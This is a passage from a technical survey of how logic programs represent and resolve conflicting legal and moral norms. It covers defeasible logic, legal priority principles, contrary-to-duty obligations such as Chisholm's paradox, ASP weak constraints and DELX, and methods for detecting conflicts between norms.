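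This settles the case of Kim, the minor who killed someone. The rule `-punish(X) :- minor(X)` counts as an exception to `punish(X) :- killed(X)`, so the court does not punish Kim. But the outcome depends on how the programmer names the predicate. If the programmer had used `spare` for the opposite of `punish`, the rules would have been `spare(X) :- minor(X)` and `-spare(X) :- killed(X)`. The homicide statute would then have been the exception, and the court would have punished Kim.

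In *Well-Founded Semantics for Extended Logic Programs with Dynamic Preferences*, Brewka calls this unequal treatment of positive and negative conclusions unjustified. Brewka also finds it hard to see how the method could represent an exception to an exception. For example, if a third statute required courts to punish killers over sixteen even if they are minors, the rule about minors would override it because the new statute's conclusion is positive.

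Defeasible logic avoids both problems by stating priorities explicitly. Antoniou, Billington and colleagues, in *Representation Results for Defeasible Logic*, describe its five ingredients:

- Facts are beyond dispute, such as that Kim is a minor.
- Strict rules have no exceptions, such as that emus are birds.
- Defeasible rules hold unless there is contrary evidence that is at least as strong, such as that birds fly.
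- Defeaters can block a conclusion but never support one. That an animal is heavy is a reason to doubt that it flies, but doesn't establish that it can't.
- A superiority relation lists which rules override which others.

With the third statute included, the law on Kim's case looks like this, where `=>` marks a defeasible rule:

```
r1: killed(X) => punish(X)
r2: minor(X) => -punish(X)
r3: killed(X), over_sixteen(X) => punish(X)
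r2 > r1
r3 > r2
```

To prove that the court does not punish Kim, the program has to establish three things:

1. Some rule for this conclusion applies. Rule r2 does, because Kim is a minor.
2. The facts and strict rules do not prove the opposite by themselves. None of them concerns punishment.
3. Every rule for the opposite conclusion either fails to apply or loses to a rule that does apply. Rule r1 applies but loses to r2. Rule r3 does not apply, because nothing in the program makes Kim over sixteen.

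If a clerk adds the fact that Kim is over sixteen, r3 applies and overrides r2, and the program derives that the court punishes Kim. The same technique handles exceptions to exceptions at any depth, as *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) points out. If the program contained only r1 and r2, with no priority between them, neither conclusion would follow.

A conclusion can win if each rule against it is overridden by some rule for it, even if no single rule overrides them all. In an example from Antoniou and colleagues, a platypus has two features that suggest it is a mammal (it is a monotreme and has fur) and two that suggest it is not (it lays eggs and has a bill). The rule about monotremes overrides the one about eggs, and the rule about fur overrides the one about bills, so the program concludes that the platypus is a mammal.

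Priorities work only between rules with directly opposite conclusions. If the second statute forbids only imprisonment, ranking it above the homicide statute has no effect. The programmer has to add the rule that punishment means prison and rank the second statute above it.

Defeasible logic is also much faster than working through maximal consistent subsets. The result in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* is that the work grows only in proportion to the size of the program, if the rules contain no variables. Antoniou and colleagues report that one implementation can deal with hundreds of thousands of rules. They also prove that every defeasible theory has an equivalent without priorities, defeaters or facts. Priorities therefore don't let an author express anything new, but they keep each exception apart from the rule it limits. (ASP's weak constraints take a different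 approach and attach a cost to breaking a rule.)

### Three legal principles for ranking rules

Defeasible logic works with whatever priorities it is given, and someone still has to decide that r2 overrides r1. Lawyers have three traditional principles for this. Zurek, in *Modeling conflicts between legal rules*, sets them out for Polish law:

| Principle | Latin name | Which rule prevails |
|---|---|---|
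| Higher | *lex superior* | The one from the higher source, as when a constitution overrides a statute |
| More specific | *lex specialis* | The one that covers a narrower range of cases |
| Later | *lex posterior* | The one enacted more recently |

Specificity settles the penguin case, since every penguin is a bird, but it does not settle Kim's case. Some killers are adults and most minors have killed nobody, so neither statute is more specific than the other. A court would have to look at the source and date of the two statutes, or at their purpose.

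The principles can also disagree. Brewka uses an American example from Thomas Gordon about a creditor with a claim on a ship. The claim is "perfected" if it also holds against other creditors. Under the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a state law, the creditor can perfect it by taking possession of the ship, but under the federal Ship Mortgage Act (SMA) the creditor can do so only by filing a statement. This creditor has the ship but has filed nothing. The UCC prevails if the later law takes priority, but the SMA prevails if the higher law does.

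Brewka gives each rule a name and writes the legal principles as rules too. In simplified notation:

```
ucc: perfected :- possession, not -perfected.
sma: -perfected :- ship, -filed, not perfected.
later(R1,R2): prefer(R1,R2) :- newer(R1,R2), not -prefer(R1,R2).
higher(R1,R2): prefer(R1,R2) :- federal(R1), state(R2), not -prefer(R1,R2).
```

Under a built-in rule, if one rule takes priority over another, the reverse is false. The two laws block each other, so the program needs a priority between them. The two principles that could supply one also block each other, so nothing follows about whether the claim is perfected. Brewka then adds a statement that, in this case, the principle about higher laws takes priority over the one about later laws. The program now derives that the SMA takes priority over the UCC, and therefore that the claim is not perfected.

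In the United States, an earlier federal law prevails over a conflicting later state law, because the Constitution makes federal law override state law. Zurek's ordering gives the same result, since it prefers the later rule only when neither source nor specificity decides. Zurek finds no clear view in the legal literature on whether source or specificity should come first. One writer treats the priority of higher law as absolute, while another allows a specific statute to be an exception to a constitutional norm, or a local law to prevail over a national one. If all three principles fail to decide, Zurek uses a fourth, that the socially more important rule prevails, which Zurek calls the most controversial.

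### Italian rulings that disagree

XAI-LAW is a system that applies the three principles to criminal law. Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-LAW*, translated articles of the Italian Criminal Code into ASP by hand, with advice from legal experts. The articles cover offences against the person and against property. One rule defines theft by snatching:

```
theft_snatch(R, V) :-
    theft(R, V, C), res_violence(R, C), not person_violence(R, V).
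```

R is the offender, V the victim and C the stolen thing. If R takes C by using force against C itself, the crime is theft by snatching, unless R also used violence against V, which makes it robbery. The exception is written directly into the rule, in Kowalski's form.

Dovier and colleagues then compared the program with past verdicts. If it had no answer set for a known case, they treated its rules as too strict and added exceptions. They also used inductive logic programming to learn rules from judgments, with about 22 examples for most groups of articles and 70 for the largest. In Italy, earlier judgments guide later decisions but do not become part of the legal code, so the program marks any conclusion that depends on a learned rule.

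Some rulings contradicted each other, and the three principles did not always help. In 2008 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for criminal cases, classified neck pain as an illness. In 2022 a court in Bari held that it is merely pain. An attacker who causes an illness has committed the offence of personal injury, so the classification affects the charge. The Bari ruling is later and the Cassation ruling comes from the higher court. Dovier and colleagues chose neither and added a rule that reports the disagreement:

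```
contradiction("not illness", "illness", I) :- only_pain(I), illness(I).
```

With this rule, the program keeps both classifications and adds a warning, whereas a constraint would have removed the answer set and left the judge with no output. The same predicate marks cases where a ruling contradicts the legal code. In one case, the offender injured the victim while snatching something, which is robbery under the encoded articles, but the court called it theft by snatching.

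Zurek's ordering would have settled the neck-pain case in favour of the Court of Cassation. But that ordering is for statutory rules, and these rulings are only guidance, so it is reasonable to leave the choice to a judge. Dovier and colleagues recommend the system for supporting decisions rather than making them. The warning rule above detects only disagreements about pain and illness, so somebody has to write another rule for each new kind of contradiction.

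### Does the more specific rule need priority?

*A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) argues that the principle that specific rules override general ones is a "red herring". The calculus works out what a person currently wants from what they have said over time. For example, your sister might tell you not to help her cook, then weeks later ask you to help with the vegetables.

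The calculus rests on inheritance. An obligation passes to more general actions, so if you must cook vegetables, you must cook. A prohibition passes to more specific actions, so if you must not cook, you must not cook vegetables. An inference of either kind lapses if the speaker later says something that contradicts it. Olson and colleagues prove twelve theorems about pairs of norms, including these cases:

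| First statement | Second statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| You must cook | You must not cook vegetables | Both hold, in either order |
| You must not cook vegetables | You must help cook vegetables | You must help, but the ban still covers other ways of cooking vegetables |
| You must help cook vegetables | You must not cook vegetables | You must not help |

The specific ban in the first row only seems to prevail over the general duty. The two don't conflict, because you can satisfy both by cooking something else. Olson and colleagues conclude that the specific norm prevails regardless of order only when the norms don't conflict. When they do, as in the other two rows, the later statement prevails.

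Each of the calculus's four inference rules already has a condition that cancels the inference if the speaker later says something contrary. So the theorems show that the calculus applies the principle about later norms consistently, but they give no independent reason to accept it.

Specificity does seem to matter in one simple case. The philosopher John Horty gives an example with two rules of etiquette: don't eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, eat it with your fingers. If your host states them in that order, the calculus treats asparagus as an exception. If the host mentions asparagus first, the later general rule cancels the exception, and you must use a fork. Most people would take the host to mean the same thing in either order. The two rules do conflict over asparagus, so specificity helps decide which one wins.

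Zurek's ordering for statutes matches the dinner guest example, since it applies specificity before date. The calculus is better suited to the situation Olson and colleagues designed it for, in which one person changes their mind. It has no theorem about higher authority, and they were still implementing it when they published.

### Choosing a set of norms by colouring a graph

The methods above settle conflicts one at a time. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (Joyce, 2020), a master's dissertation that went online in 2025, presents a method that chooses a whole set of norms at once. Each norm is a point on a graph, and a line joins any two norms that conflict. A standard algorithm colours the points so that conflicting norms never share a colour. The method then scores each colour and keeps the norms of the colour with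 the best score.

The score depends on the chosen policy. To favour higher authorities, the program counts how often a norm of that colour conflicts with one from a lower authority. Joyce gives similar formulas for favouring later or more specific norms, but the printed versions seem to contain errors. The formula for later norms gives higher scores to earlier ones, and the formula for specific norms gives higher scores to those with fewer conditions.

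Joyce proves that the chosen set is always admissible, a notion from the argumentation theory that Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. A set of arguments is admissible if no two of its members attack each other and the set attacks every argument that attacks a member. The guarantee is weak because Joyce assumes that all conflicts are mutual. Every norm therefore attacks its own attackers, so any set without internal conflicts is admissible, including one that leaves out the most important norm.

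A policy meant to favour higher authorities can make the program drop a constitutional right and keep a statute. Suppose the statute conflicts with the right and with three regulations. The right and the regulations don't conflict with one another, so they share a colour, and the statute has its own. The statute's colour scores 3 because the statute outranks the three regulations. The other colour scores only 1, because the right outranks the statute and the regulations outrank nothing, so the program keeps the statute.

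A refinement called curtailment keeps the losing norms but suspends them whenever they conflict with a norm already in the set. Suppose an employee has to work from nine to five and take a lunch break from twelve to one. If the lunch rule comes first, the duty to work shrinks to the hours before and after lunch. If the duty to work comes first, the lunch break disappears. The result still depends on the order in which the program adds the norms.

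Joyce tested two versions without curtailment on sets of 16 artificial norms with randomly placed conflicts. The main measure was the number of norms that survived, which fell as conflicts increased. Joyce also scored how often the surviving norms outranked the ones they displaced. Because the norms had no content, neither measure can show whether the method keeps the norms a lawyer or ethicist would keep.

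### Who ranks the rules?

One could object that priorities only record how someone has resolved a conflict, and that the person who ranks the rules still has to make the hard decision.

*A decision-support system applied to Law* (2026) gives the example of an article of European law that allows organisations to process sensitive personal data only under certain conditions. The developers inferred an unwritten default rule that forbids such processing, then added a rule that makes the permission prevail over it. They recommend writing such rules with legal experts, because the text of the law does not contain them.

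Experts can also disagree about whether one rule is an exception to another. *ContextLens* (2026) applies the three principles to the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Article 6 lists the general grounds for processing personal data, and Article 9 sets special conditions for sensitive data such as health records. *ContextLens* treats Article 9 as an exception that overrides Article 6, but it cites other writers who think an organisation must satisfy both. If a clinic meets a condition in Article 9 but has no ground under Article 6, its processing is lawful on the first reading and unlawful on the second. The principle that specific rules prevail can't settle this, because the dispute is about whether Article 9 replaces the general rule or adds to it.

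The amount of work is another difficulty. A program with 500 rules, about the size of the British Nationality Act translation, has 124,750 pairs of rules. Most pairs never conflict, but somebody has to find the ones that do. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) calls defining all the rules and their relations "a monumental undertaking". It adds that even deciding whether a special law applies can require knowing the legal status of the people involved, such as whether someone is a consumer.

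Brewka's method is a partial reply, because it ranks principles instead of individual rules. One statement that higher law prevails over later law can settle many conflicts, and the program derives the priorities between individual rules from their dates and sources. A person still has to rank the principles. In one of Brewka's examples, two rules each conclude that the other takes priority, and the program derives nothing from them. In law, the final decision usually rests with a constitution or a court.

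Not all rules have to be ranked in advance. Defeasible logic draws no conclusion from an unranked conflict, and XAI-LAW reports the unranked conflicts that its authors expected. An explicit priority is also easier to criticise than one implied by the order of Prolog rules or by a cut, because a lawyer who reads `r2 > r1` can ask why the protection of minors comes first.

The program doesn't make the decision, as the objection says, but this is only a problem if people expect it to. In *Law and Logic*, Prakken and Sartor (2015) note that legislators can't foresee every case, so laws contain broad exceptions, such as self-defence, that need interpretation. A priority can make self-defence override the ban on killing, but it can't determine whether a particular killing was self-defence.

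The objection is more serious for moral norms. A statute has a date and comes from a legislature with the authority to pass it. The duties to tell the truth and to protect a friend have no date or comparable source, so the principles that favor later rules and rules from a higher authority don't apply to them. Specificity may help, as it did for Constant, but people then disagree about whether the exception is justified. The Andersons learned priorities from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases, which leaves the ranking to whoever chooses the ethicists and the cases.

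## How do programs handle duties that arise when another duty is broken?

Breaking a duty often creates a new one, such as a duty to apologise or pay compensation. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only once somebody has broken another duty. The original duty still stands after a breach, whereas an exception cancels it, so a person who relies on an exception has done nothing wrong.

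*Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) gives examples from the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Organisations that certify high-risk AI systems must meet a list of requirements. If an organisation fails to meet them, the authority responsible for it must restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation.

### Jones and his neighbours

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published an example that shows how hard such duties are to formalise:

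1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones does not go.

Logicians widely regard these sentences as consistent, and as independent, meaning that none of them follows from the others. Standard deontic logic cannot represent them that way. It adds three principles to ordinary logic:

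- Necessitation: whatever is logically provable is obligatory.
- Axiom K: if it is obligatory that p implies q, and p is obligatory, then q is obligatory.
- Axiom D: if p is obligatory, then not-p is not obligatory.

With g for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them", the contradiction takes eight lines:

1. Og
2. O(g → t)
3. ¬g → O¬t
4. ¬g
5. Og → Ot (from line 2, by axiom K)
6. Ot (from lines 1 and 5)
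7. O¬t (from lines 3 and 4)
8. ¬O¬t (from line 6, by axiom D)

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other. Without axiom D, Jones would still have a duty to tell and a duty not to tell, which is enough for deontic explosion.

The translation puts the O outside the conditional in line 2 and inside it in line 3. Making the two lines match removes the contradiction, but then one line follows from another. If line 2 becomes g → Ot, it follows from line 4 alone, because classical logic counts a conditional as true whenever its condition is false. The same reasoning shows that if Jones goes, he ought to burn down his neighbours' house. If line 3 becomes O(¬g → ¬t) instead, it follows from line 1 alone, and so does a duty to tell them if he does not go.

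The norms are fine, but their encoding is faulty. Someone who checked this rule base for contradictions would find one and might delete a good norm to resolve it.

Gupta and colleagues give a version of the example in which time plays no part: there ought to be no dogs; if there are no dogs, there ought to be no warning signs; if there are dogs, there ought to be warning signs; and there are dogs. This answers the possible objection that the duties in the Jones example hold at different times, since his duty to help lapses when it is too late to go.

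A simple ASP program avoids the contradiction:

```
obligatory(go).
obligatory(tell) :- go.
forbidden(tell) :- -go.
-go.
```

The program derives that going is obligatory and telling is forbidden, as we want. It is less helpful to Jones before he decides. Without the last line, it derives that he ought to go but not that he ought to tell anyone. We could add the rule `obligatory(tell) :- obligatory(go)`, but then telling becomes both obligatory and forbidden when he stays at home. A good method has to derive the duty to tell while Jones may still go, and withdraw it if he stays at home.

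### Choosing the least bad outcome

*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, by Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, encodes each norm as a weak constraint, which sets a penalty for breaking it. A weak constraint starts with `:~` and ends with a weight and a level, such as `[1:2]` for a weight of 1 at level 2. The solver adds up the weights of the violated constraints at each level and looks for the answer set with the lowest total at the highest level, using lower levels only to break ties.

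Every program in this method has the same core. For each action, the core generates all the combinations of obligatory or not, forbidden or not, and done or not. Ordinary constraints then remove any outcome in which an action is both obligatory and forbidden, an obligatory action is not done, or a forbidden action is done. Each obligation or prohibition also adds a penalty of 1 at level 1, so the solver does not add duties without a reason.

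Hatschka (2022), in *Representing Normative Reasoning in Answer Set Programming Using Weak Constraints*, a master's thesis on the same method, adds these lines for Jones (with the names written out):

```
:~ -obligatory(help). [1:2]
:~ do(help), -obligatory(tell). [1:2]
:~ -do(help), -forbidden(tell). [1:2]
-do(help).
```

The first line charges 1 at level 2 for any outcome in which helping is not obligatory. The next two do the same for the conditional duties, and the last records that Jones does not help. The costs are:

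| Status of telling | Cost at level 2 | Cost at level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| obligatory | 2 | 1 |
| neither obligatory nor forbidden | 2 | 0 |
| forbidden | 1 | 1 |

All three outcomes incur a penalty of 1 at level 2 for the first line, because the core does not allow an obligation that Jones fails to carry out. Those in which telling is not forbidden incur another 1 for the third line, so the solver picks the outcome in which telling is forbidden. Outcomes that also forbid helping incur 1 more at level 1, so the solver never picks them. If we delete the fact that Jones does not help, the best outcome makes both helping and telling obligatory, with a penalty of 0 at level 2 and 2 at level 1, so the method passes both halves of the test.

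However, the winning answer set for the Jones who stays at home contains `-obligatory(help)`, which reads as if he had no duty to help. Hatschka explains that "obligatory" in these programs means that an action is part of the best course available, so the term excludes any duty that Jones can no longer fulfil. This definition is reasonable for a machine deciding what to do next, but misleading for anyone who wants to know whether Jones did wrong. The only sign of the breach is the cost of 1 at level 2, which doesn't identify the norm he broke.

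The problem is more obvious in Forrester's paradox, where Smith ought not to kill Jones, but if he does, he ought to kill him gently. Smith kills him. Killing gently implies killing, so in standard deontic logic a duty to kill gently implies a duty to kill, which again produces a contradiction, this time with the duty not to kill. Hatschka's program correctly derives only the duty to kill gently. Its answer set also includes the statement that killing is not forbidden.

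*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* warns against treating a contrary-to-duty obligation as an exception. In its example, a cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. As an exception, a cottage by the sea may have a fence. An inland fence is still a breach, even if it is white. The program distinguishes the two cases by requiring white paint only inland. But once the fence exists, the core rules out a prohibition on it, so both answer sets list the fence as not forbidden.

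#### Who sets the costs?

The weights and levels in Jones's case are easy to choose because they can be the same for all his duties. They are harder to choose in another of Hatschka's examples, the considerate assassin. The assassin should not kill the witness and should not offer anyone cigarettes, but an assassin who kills the witness should offer him a cigarette. In the example, the assassin kills the witness.

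If all three norms have weight 1 at level 2, offering and not offering carry the same penalty, and the solver returns both. Hatschka puts the duty to offer at level 3, so it takes precedence, and acknowledges that there are several ways to set the levels. Levels work like the priorities discussed earlier, but weights also let several small duties together match or outweigh a large one. If three lesser duties have weight 1 each and a conflicting duty has weight 3, breaking all three carries the same penalty as breaking the one. The method requires someone to decide whether that trade is fair, even when the duties seem impossible to compare.

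### Ethical Pac-Man

Hatschka and colleagues tested the method on the video game Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze eating pellets and loses if a ghost touches him. Eating a large pellet frightens the two ghosts for a while, during which he can eat them for extra points. A learning agent trained to score points therefore learns to eat ghosts.

The experiment added ethical rules that the agent had not learned. The "vegan" rule forbids eating either ghost, and the "vegetarian" rule forbids eating only the blue one. Before each move, the ASP program finds the moves that comply best with the rules, and the agent chooses among them. The comparison system, which Neufeld and colleagues published in 2021, does this with a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic. In both cases, the agent trained on 250 games, then played 1,000 test games from the same starting position.

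| Rule | System | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten | Orange ghosts eaten | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | defeasible logic | 90.7% | 1,210 | 23 | 20 | 10.1 s |
| Vegan | weak constraints | 91.2% | 1,217 | 13 | 18 | 6.7 s |
| Vegetarian | defeasible logic | 94.0% | 1,414 | 10 | 790 | 9.8 s |
| Vegetarian | weak constraints | 90.6% | 1,366 | 1 | 788 | 6.5 s |
| Weak vegan | weak constraints | 89.9% | 1,204 | 2 | 43 | 6.7 s |

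(The ghost columns give totals over 1,000 games.)

Weak constraints were about a third faster. Under the vegan rule, the drop to 31 ghosts eaten from 43 is small enough to be chance. The vegetarian results show a clearer trade-off, with one forbidden ghost eaten instead of ten, but 34 fewer wins. Hatschka attributes the losses to Pac-Man running into the dangerous orange ghost to avoid eating the frightened blue one. The separately trained agents may also have differed in skill.

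Some breaches are unavoidable. Pac-Man can be trapped between two frightened ghosts, or reach a large pellet at the same moment as a ghost and eat both. The solver then chooses the least bad move. Moving towards an adjacent ghost breaks a constraint at level 4, moving towards a more distant ghost at level 3, and standing still next to a ghost at level 2.

Only the "weak vegan" rules include anything like a contrary-to-duty obligation. They forbid eating the blue ghost, forbid eating the orange one unless Pac-Man has already eaten a ghost, and require him to stop for one move after eating either. He ate only 45 ghosts in 1,000 games, so the duty to stop rarely arose, and Hatschka and colleagues don't report how often he obeyed it. They say the stops lowered the average score, but 45 short pauses can hardly account for a drop of 13 points per game. The experiments are good evidence that weak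 constraints can steer an agent in real time, but they barely test how it behaves after a breach.

Even a simple norm can take a lot of work to encode. "Do not eat a ghost" became 17 weak constraints, plus separate code to signal to the solver when a ghost was close. Hatschka and colleagues expect more trouble with duties to maintain a condition. Keeping a child dry, for example, might require keeping the child indoors when rain is coming.

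### Constraints that a breach switches off

Gupta and colleagues use no costs. They write norms as ordinary constraints, as described earlier, and run them in s(CASP), a system that works backwards from a query like Prolog but follows the rules of ASP. To allow for breaches, they write the duty in a self-defeating form that a proof from elsewhere can pre-empt. Jones's case becomes:

```
-go :- not go, not -go.
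:- go, not tell.
:- -go, not -tell.
-go.
```

The first line leaves the program without an answer set if it can prove neither that Jones goes nor that he doesn't. Here the last line states that he does not go, so the condition `not -go` fails and the first line has no effect. The second line does not apply either. The third excludes any answer set that lacks `-tell`. If the program includes telling and not telling as options, Jones stays at home and tells nobody in the only answer set, so there is no contradiction.

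The weakness appears before Jones decides whether to go. If we delete the last line and make going and not going options too, the program has two answer sets: one where Jones goes and tells them, and one where he stays at home and keeps quiet. Gupta and colleagues present this as the right result, but the program treats both outcomes as equally acceptable. Choosing not to go is enough to cancel the duty to go, so the duty only rules out leaving it undecided whether Jones goes. A robot using this program to choose a plan would have no reason to help.

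Gupta and colleagues compare dropping a violated obligation to what a person would do. But people who stop planning around a duty they can no longer fulfil usually still think they broke it, and Jones's neighbours would think so too. A second version of the program derives a marker called `ignore_obligation` when Jones stays at home. This leaves a record, but the marker appears whatever his reason for staying, so the duty is no stronger.

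In their longer, stricter example, Jones has borrowed Smith's car and must return it, preferably by noon and with the battery as full as before. The program allows a failure only for certain reasons, such as a wrecked car or an illness. When Jones falls ill at eight and returns the car at two in the afternoon, the program derives `fail_to_return_by_noon`, and its proof includes the illness. But if he is late because he went to the beach, no rule supports the failure and the program has no answer set. The program therefore handles excused failures, which are closer to exceptions, but fails on the inexcusable breaches that contrary-to-duty obligations are meant for.

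With weak constraints, the program's answer is that Jones should help while he still can, but someone has to choose the numbers. The s(CASP) version needs no numbers and explains its answers well, but it either gives him no reason to help or fails when he has no excuse. Neither version keeps his original duty in the answer after he breaks it. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* also drops the original duty, because it derives a duty only if that duty is consistent with the facts.

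### Keeping the broken duty in the answer

Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre, in *Deontic Equilibrium Logic with eXplicit negation*, keep the duty by weakening axiom D. Their logic, DELX, treats "p is obligatory" and "p is forbidden" as separate statements that may both hold once p is settled. In ASP, the new axiom is one constraint:

```
:- obligatory(P), forbidden(P), not holds(P), not -holds(P).
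```

The program excludes an answer set in which P is both obligatory and forbidden only if it derives neither that P holds nor that P doesn't hold. For example, an inland fence is forbidden, but if one exists, it must be white, and a duty to have a white fence implies a duty to have a fence. Once the owner has built a fence, it is therefore both forbidden and obligatory, and the program keeps both statements because the fence already exists.

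Cabalar and colleagues also define a conditional duty that works well in the Jones example. The duty "if p, do q" applies when p is true, or when p is obligatory and the program cannot derive that p is false. Before Jones decides, he ought to go to help his neighbours, so he also ought to tell them he is coming. Once he stays at home, the program can derive that he did not go, so the duty to tell them lapses. The table compares the three methods.

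| Method | Before Jones decides | After he stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| Weak constraints | He must go and tell them | He must not tell them; going is listed as not obligatory |
| s(CASP) constraints | He may go and tell them, or stay and keep quiet | He does not tell them; no duties are listed |
| DELX | He must go and tell them | He must not tell them; he still had to go, and did not |

DELX gives the best answers here, but its weaker axiom makes some conflicts between rules harder to detect. In the case of Kim, the minor who killed someone, the program has no answer set before the court decides, which reveals the conflict between the two statutes. Once the court has punished Kim or decided not to, the program is consistent again, with one statute violated. Cabalar and colleagues intend this, because nothing is left to decide. But someone who tests the rules only on closed cases, with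 the outcomes entered as facts, will miss the conflict unless they also look for violations.

Cabalar and Moar implemented the logic in a solver called *deolingo*, which distinguishes violated obligations from unfulfilled ones. An obligation is violated when the program can derive that the required act did not happen, and unfulfilled when it merely cannot derive that the act did happen.

#### A taxi in a hurricane

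*Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) uses deolingo to supervise a simulated taxi in a test that relies mainly on contrary-to-duty obligations. A taxi with a passenger must be at the destination. This is impossible at pick-up, so the taxi immediately breaks the duty and acquires another, to head towards the destination. In a hurricane, it must be somewhere safe, and if it isn't, it must head for safety, which takes priority over the passenger's trip. For each possible action, the solver derives the duties that would apply and counts the violations. The taxi may choose only among the actions with the fewest violations.

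Neufeld and van Berkel trained the agent for two million steps and compared 100 episodes with the supervisor and 100 without:

| | Without supervisor | With supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers delivered | 98% | 55% |
| Average violations: not at a safe place | 10.01 | 7.98 |
| Average violations: not heading for safety | 6.97 | 0 |
| Average violations: not at the destination | 2.66 | 6.24 |
| Average violations: not heading for the destination | 0.39 | 0 |

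The supervised taxi never broke either contrary-to-duty obligation, but it delivered far fewer passengers. Neufeld and van Berkel explain that it sometimes waited at a safe place until the episode ran out of time. Waiting is sensible in a hurricane, but the figures do not show how many deliveries it missed for that reason.

Because deolingo keeps broken duties in the answer, the supervisor can also report them. In one example, a passenger asks the taxi to go east to a hotel, but the taxi goes west. The explanation lists the unfulfilled duties to be at the destination and to head towards it, and gives the hurricane and the duty to reach safety as the reasons for going west. A passenger could reasonably accept this explanation. It would be false to report that the taxi had no duty to go to the hotel.

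The supervisor does not entirely avoid the problem of choosing numbers, since counting violations gives every broken duty the same weight. When tied actions all break some duty, it can compare the values behind the duties, such as safety and doing one's job, but somebody has to rank those values too.

It is also odd that the taxi breaks a duty the moment a passenger gets in, since the real duty is to arrive within a reasonable time. *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) combines DELX with a logic of time so that norms can refer to later events. With a deadline, a program could distinguish a taxi that is still on its way from one that has failed to arrive.

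## How can a rule base be checked for conflicts before it is used?

Priorities, exceptions and weak constraints can settle a conflict only after someone has noticed it. A computer can help find conflicts beforehand by searching for situations where two norms both apply and require incompatible things.

### Matching norms in pairs

The simplest method takes two norms at a time and tests whether they could cover the same act. Santos and colleagues describe a version that Vasconcelos and colleagues published in 2009, with an example from a rescue operation. One norm obliges a team to deploy a sensor at grid position (X, Y) and another forbids it, but each norm covers only some positions:

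| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to deploy the sensor | 10 to 50 | 5 to 45 |
| Ban on deploying the sensor | 5 to 60 | 15 to 40 |
| Overlap | 10 to 50 | 15 to 40 |

The check has three steps:

1. Make the two actions identical by choosing values for their variables. Both norms are about the same sensor, so it is enough to use the same X and the same Y in both. Logicians call this operation unification, and Prolog performs it whenever it matches a query with the head of a rule.
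2. Combine the limits on the variables and test whether any position satisfies them all. Here, every position in the overlap does. (Santos and colleagues print its upper limit for X as 60, which must be a slip, because the duty stops at 50.)
3. Test whether the two norms are in force at the same time.

If all three steps succeed, the norms may conflict, depending on what the duty means. If the team only has to put the sensor somewhere in the region, it can choose a position where Y is 10 and obey both norms. But if a commander names the exact position later and it lies in the overlap, the team cannot obey both.

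Unification is fast, since its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the norms. Vasconcelos and colleagues designed their method for agents that are already running, but Vasconcelos and Norman adapted it to contracts that have not yet taken effect. Their contracts consist of rules that add or remove norms when agents act. Two such rules conflict if the same circumstances can trigger both and the norms they add conflict.

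### Following norms through an ontology

To find indirect conflicts, a checker also needs an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate.

Santos and colleagues illustrate this with a checker called OnCheckIn and a norm that permits calls for papers at "the University". According to the ontology, an organisation called UFF belongs to the University, the Computing Institute is part of UFF, professor is a role at the institute, and John holds that role. The program copies the norm down this chain until it has one that permits John to issue a call for papers. Suppose a separate norm forbids John to issue one. The original permission and the prohibition apply to different entities, but the last copy of the permission also applies to John, so comparing it directly with the prohibition reveals the conflict.

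Related checkers also use information about whether one action is a special case of another, a part of it, a precondition for it, or incompatible with it. For example, given that nobody can ask a question while keeping silent, such a checker would find the conflict described earlier between the norms for attendees and students.

Another system, OWL-POLAR, checks norms with a general-purpose ontology reasoner. To test two norms, it constructs a situation in which they would conflict and uses the reasoner to determine whether the ontology allows that situation. It can also find norms that never take effect, for instance because whatever activates them also makes them expire.

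This kind of reasoning can be very slow, so Aphale and colleagues check the activities that matter most to an organisation's goals, judged partly by how often they occur in its plans. However, a situational conflict may well involve an activity that rarely occurs.

### Searching for a state with a conflict

An answer set programming (ASP) solver can search through possible circumstances by itself. The programmer replaces the facts of a particular case with a choice rule, which lets the solver include any, all or none of the statements in braces:

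```
{ killed(kim); minor(kim) }.

obligatory(punish(X)) :- killed(X).
forbidden(punish(X)) :- minor(X).
conflict(A) :- obligatory(A), forbidden(A).

found :- conflict(A).
:- not found.
```

The choice rule creates four possible states. The last line removes every state without a conflict, so the solver returns one answer set, in which Kim has killed someone and is a minor. If the program had no answer set, no combination of the listed facts would lead to a conflict.

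The search works because `obligatory` and `forbidden` are separate predicates. If the programmer had used `punish` and `-punish`, the built-in constraint against contradictions would have removed the state we are looking for.

Inclezan (2023), in *An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies*, avoids this problem by turning the rules into data. The solver can then record that an action is both permitted and not permitted without discarding the answer set. The framework is for policies in AOPL, a language that Gelfond and Lobo introduced in 2008. Its rules state what an agent may or must do, and they can be strict or defeasible. The main example is a short military policy:

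1. An officer is not allowed to command a mission they authorised.
2. A colonel is allowed to command a mission they authorised.
3. A military observer can never authorise a mission.
4. An officer must command a mission if a superior orders it.

Inclezan's definitions give the following results for different officers who might take command:

| Officer | Result |
|---|---|
| A colonel who authorised the mission | Inconsistent: statement 2 permits it and statement 1 forbids it |
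| The same colonel, if statements 1 and 2 are defeasible and neither has priority | Ambiguous: permitted in one answer set and forbidden in another |
| A captain who did not authorise the mission | Underspecified: no statement permits or forbids it |
| A captain who authorised the mission and has orders to command it | Obligatory but forbidden |

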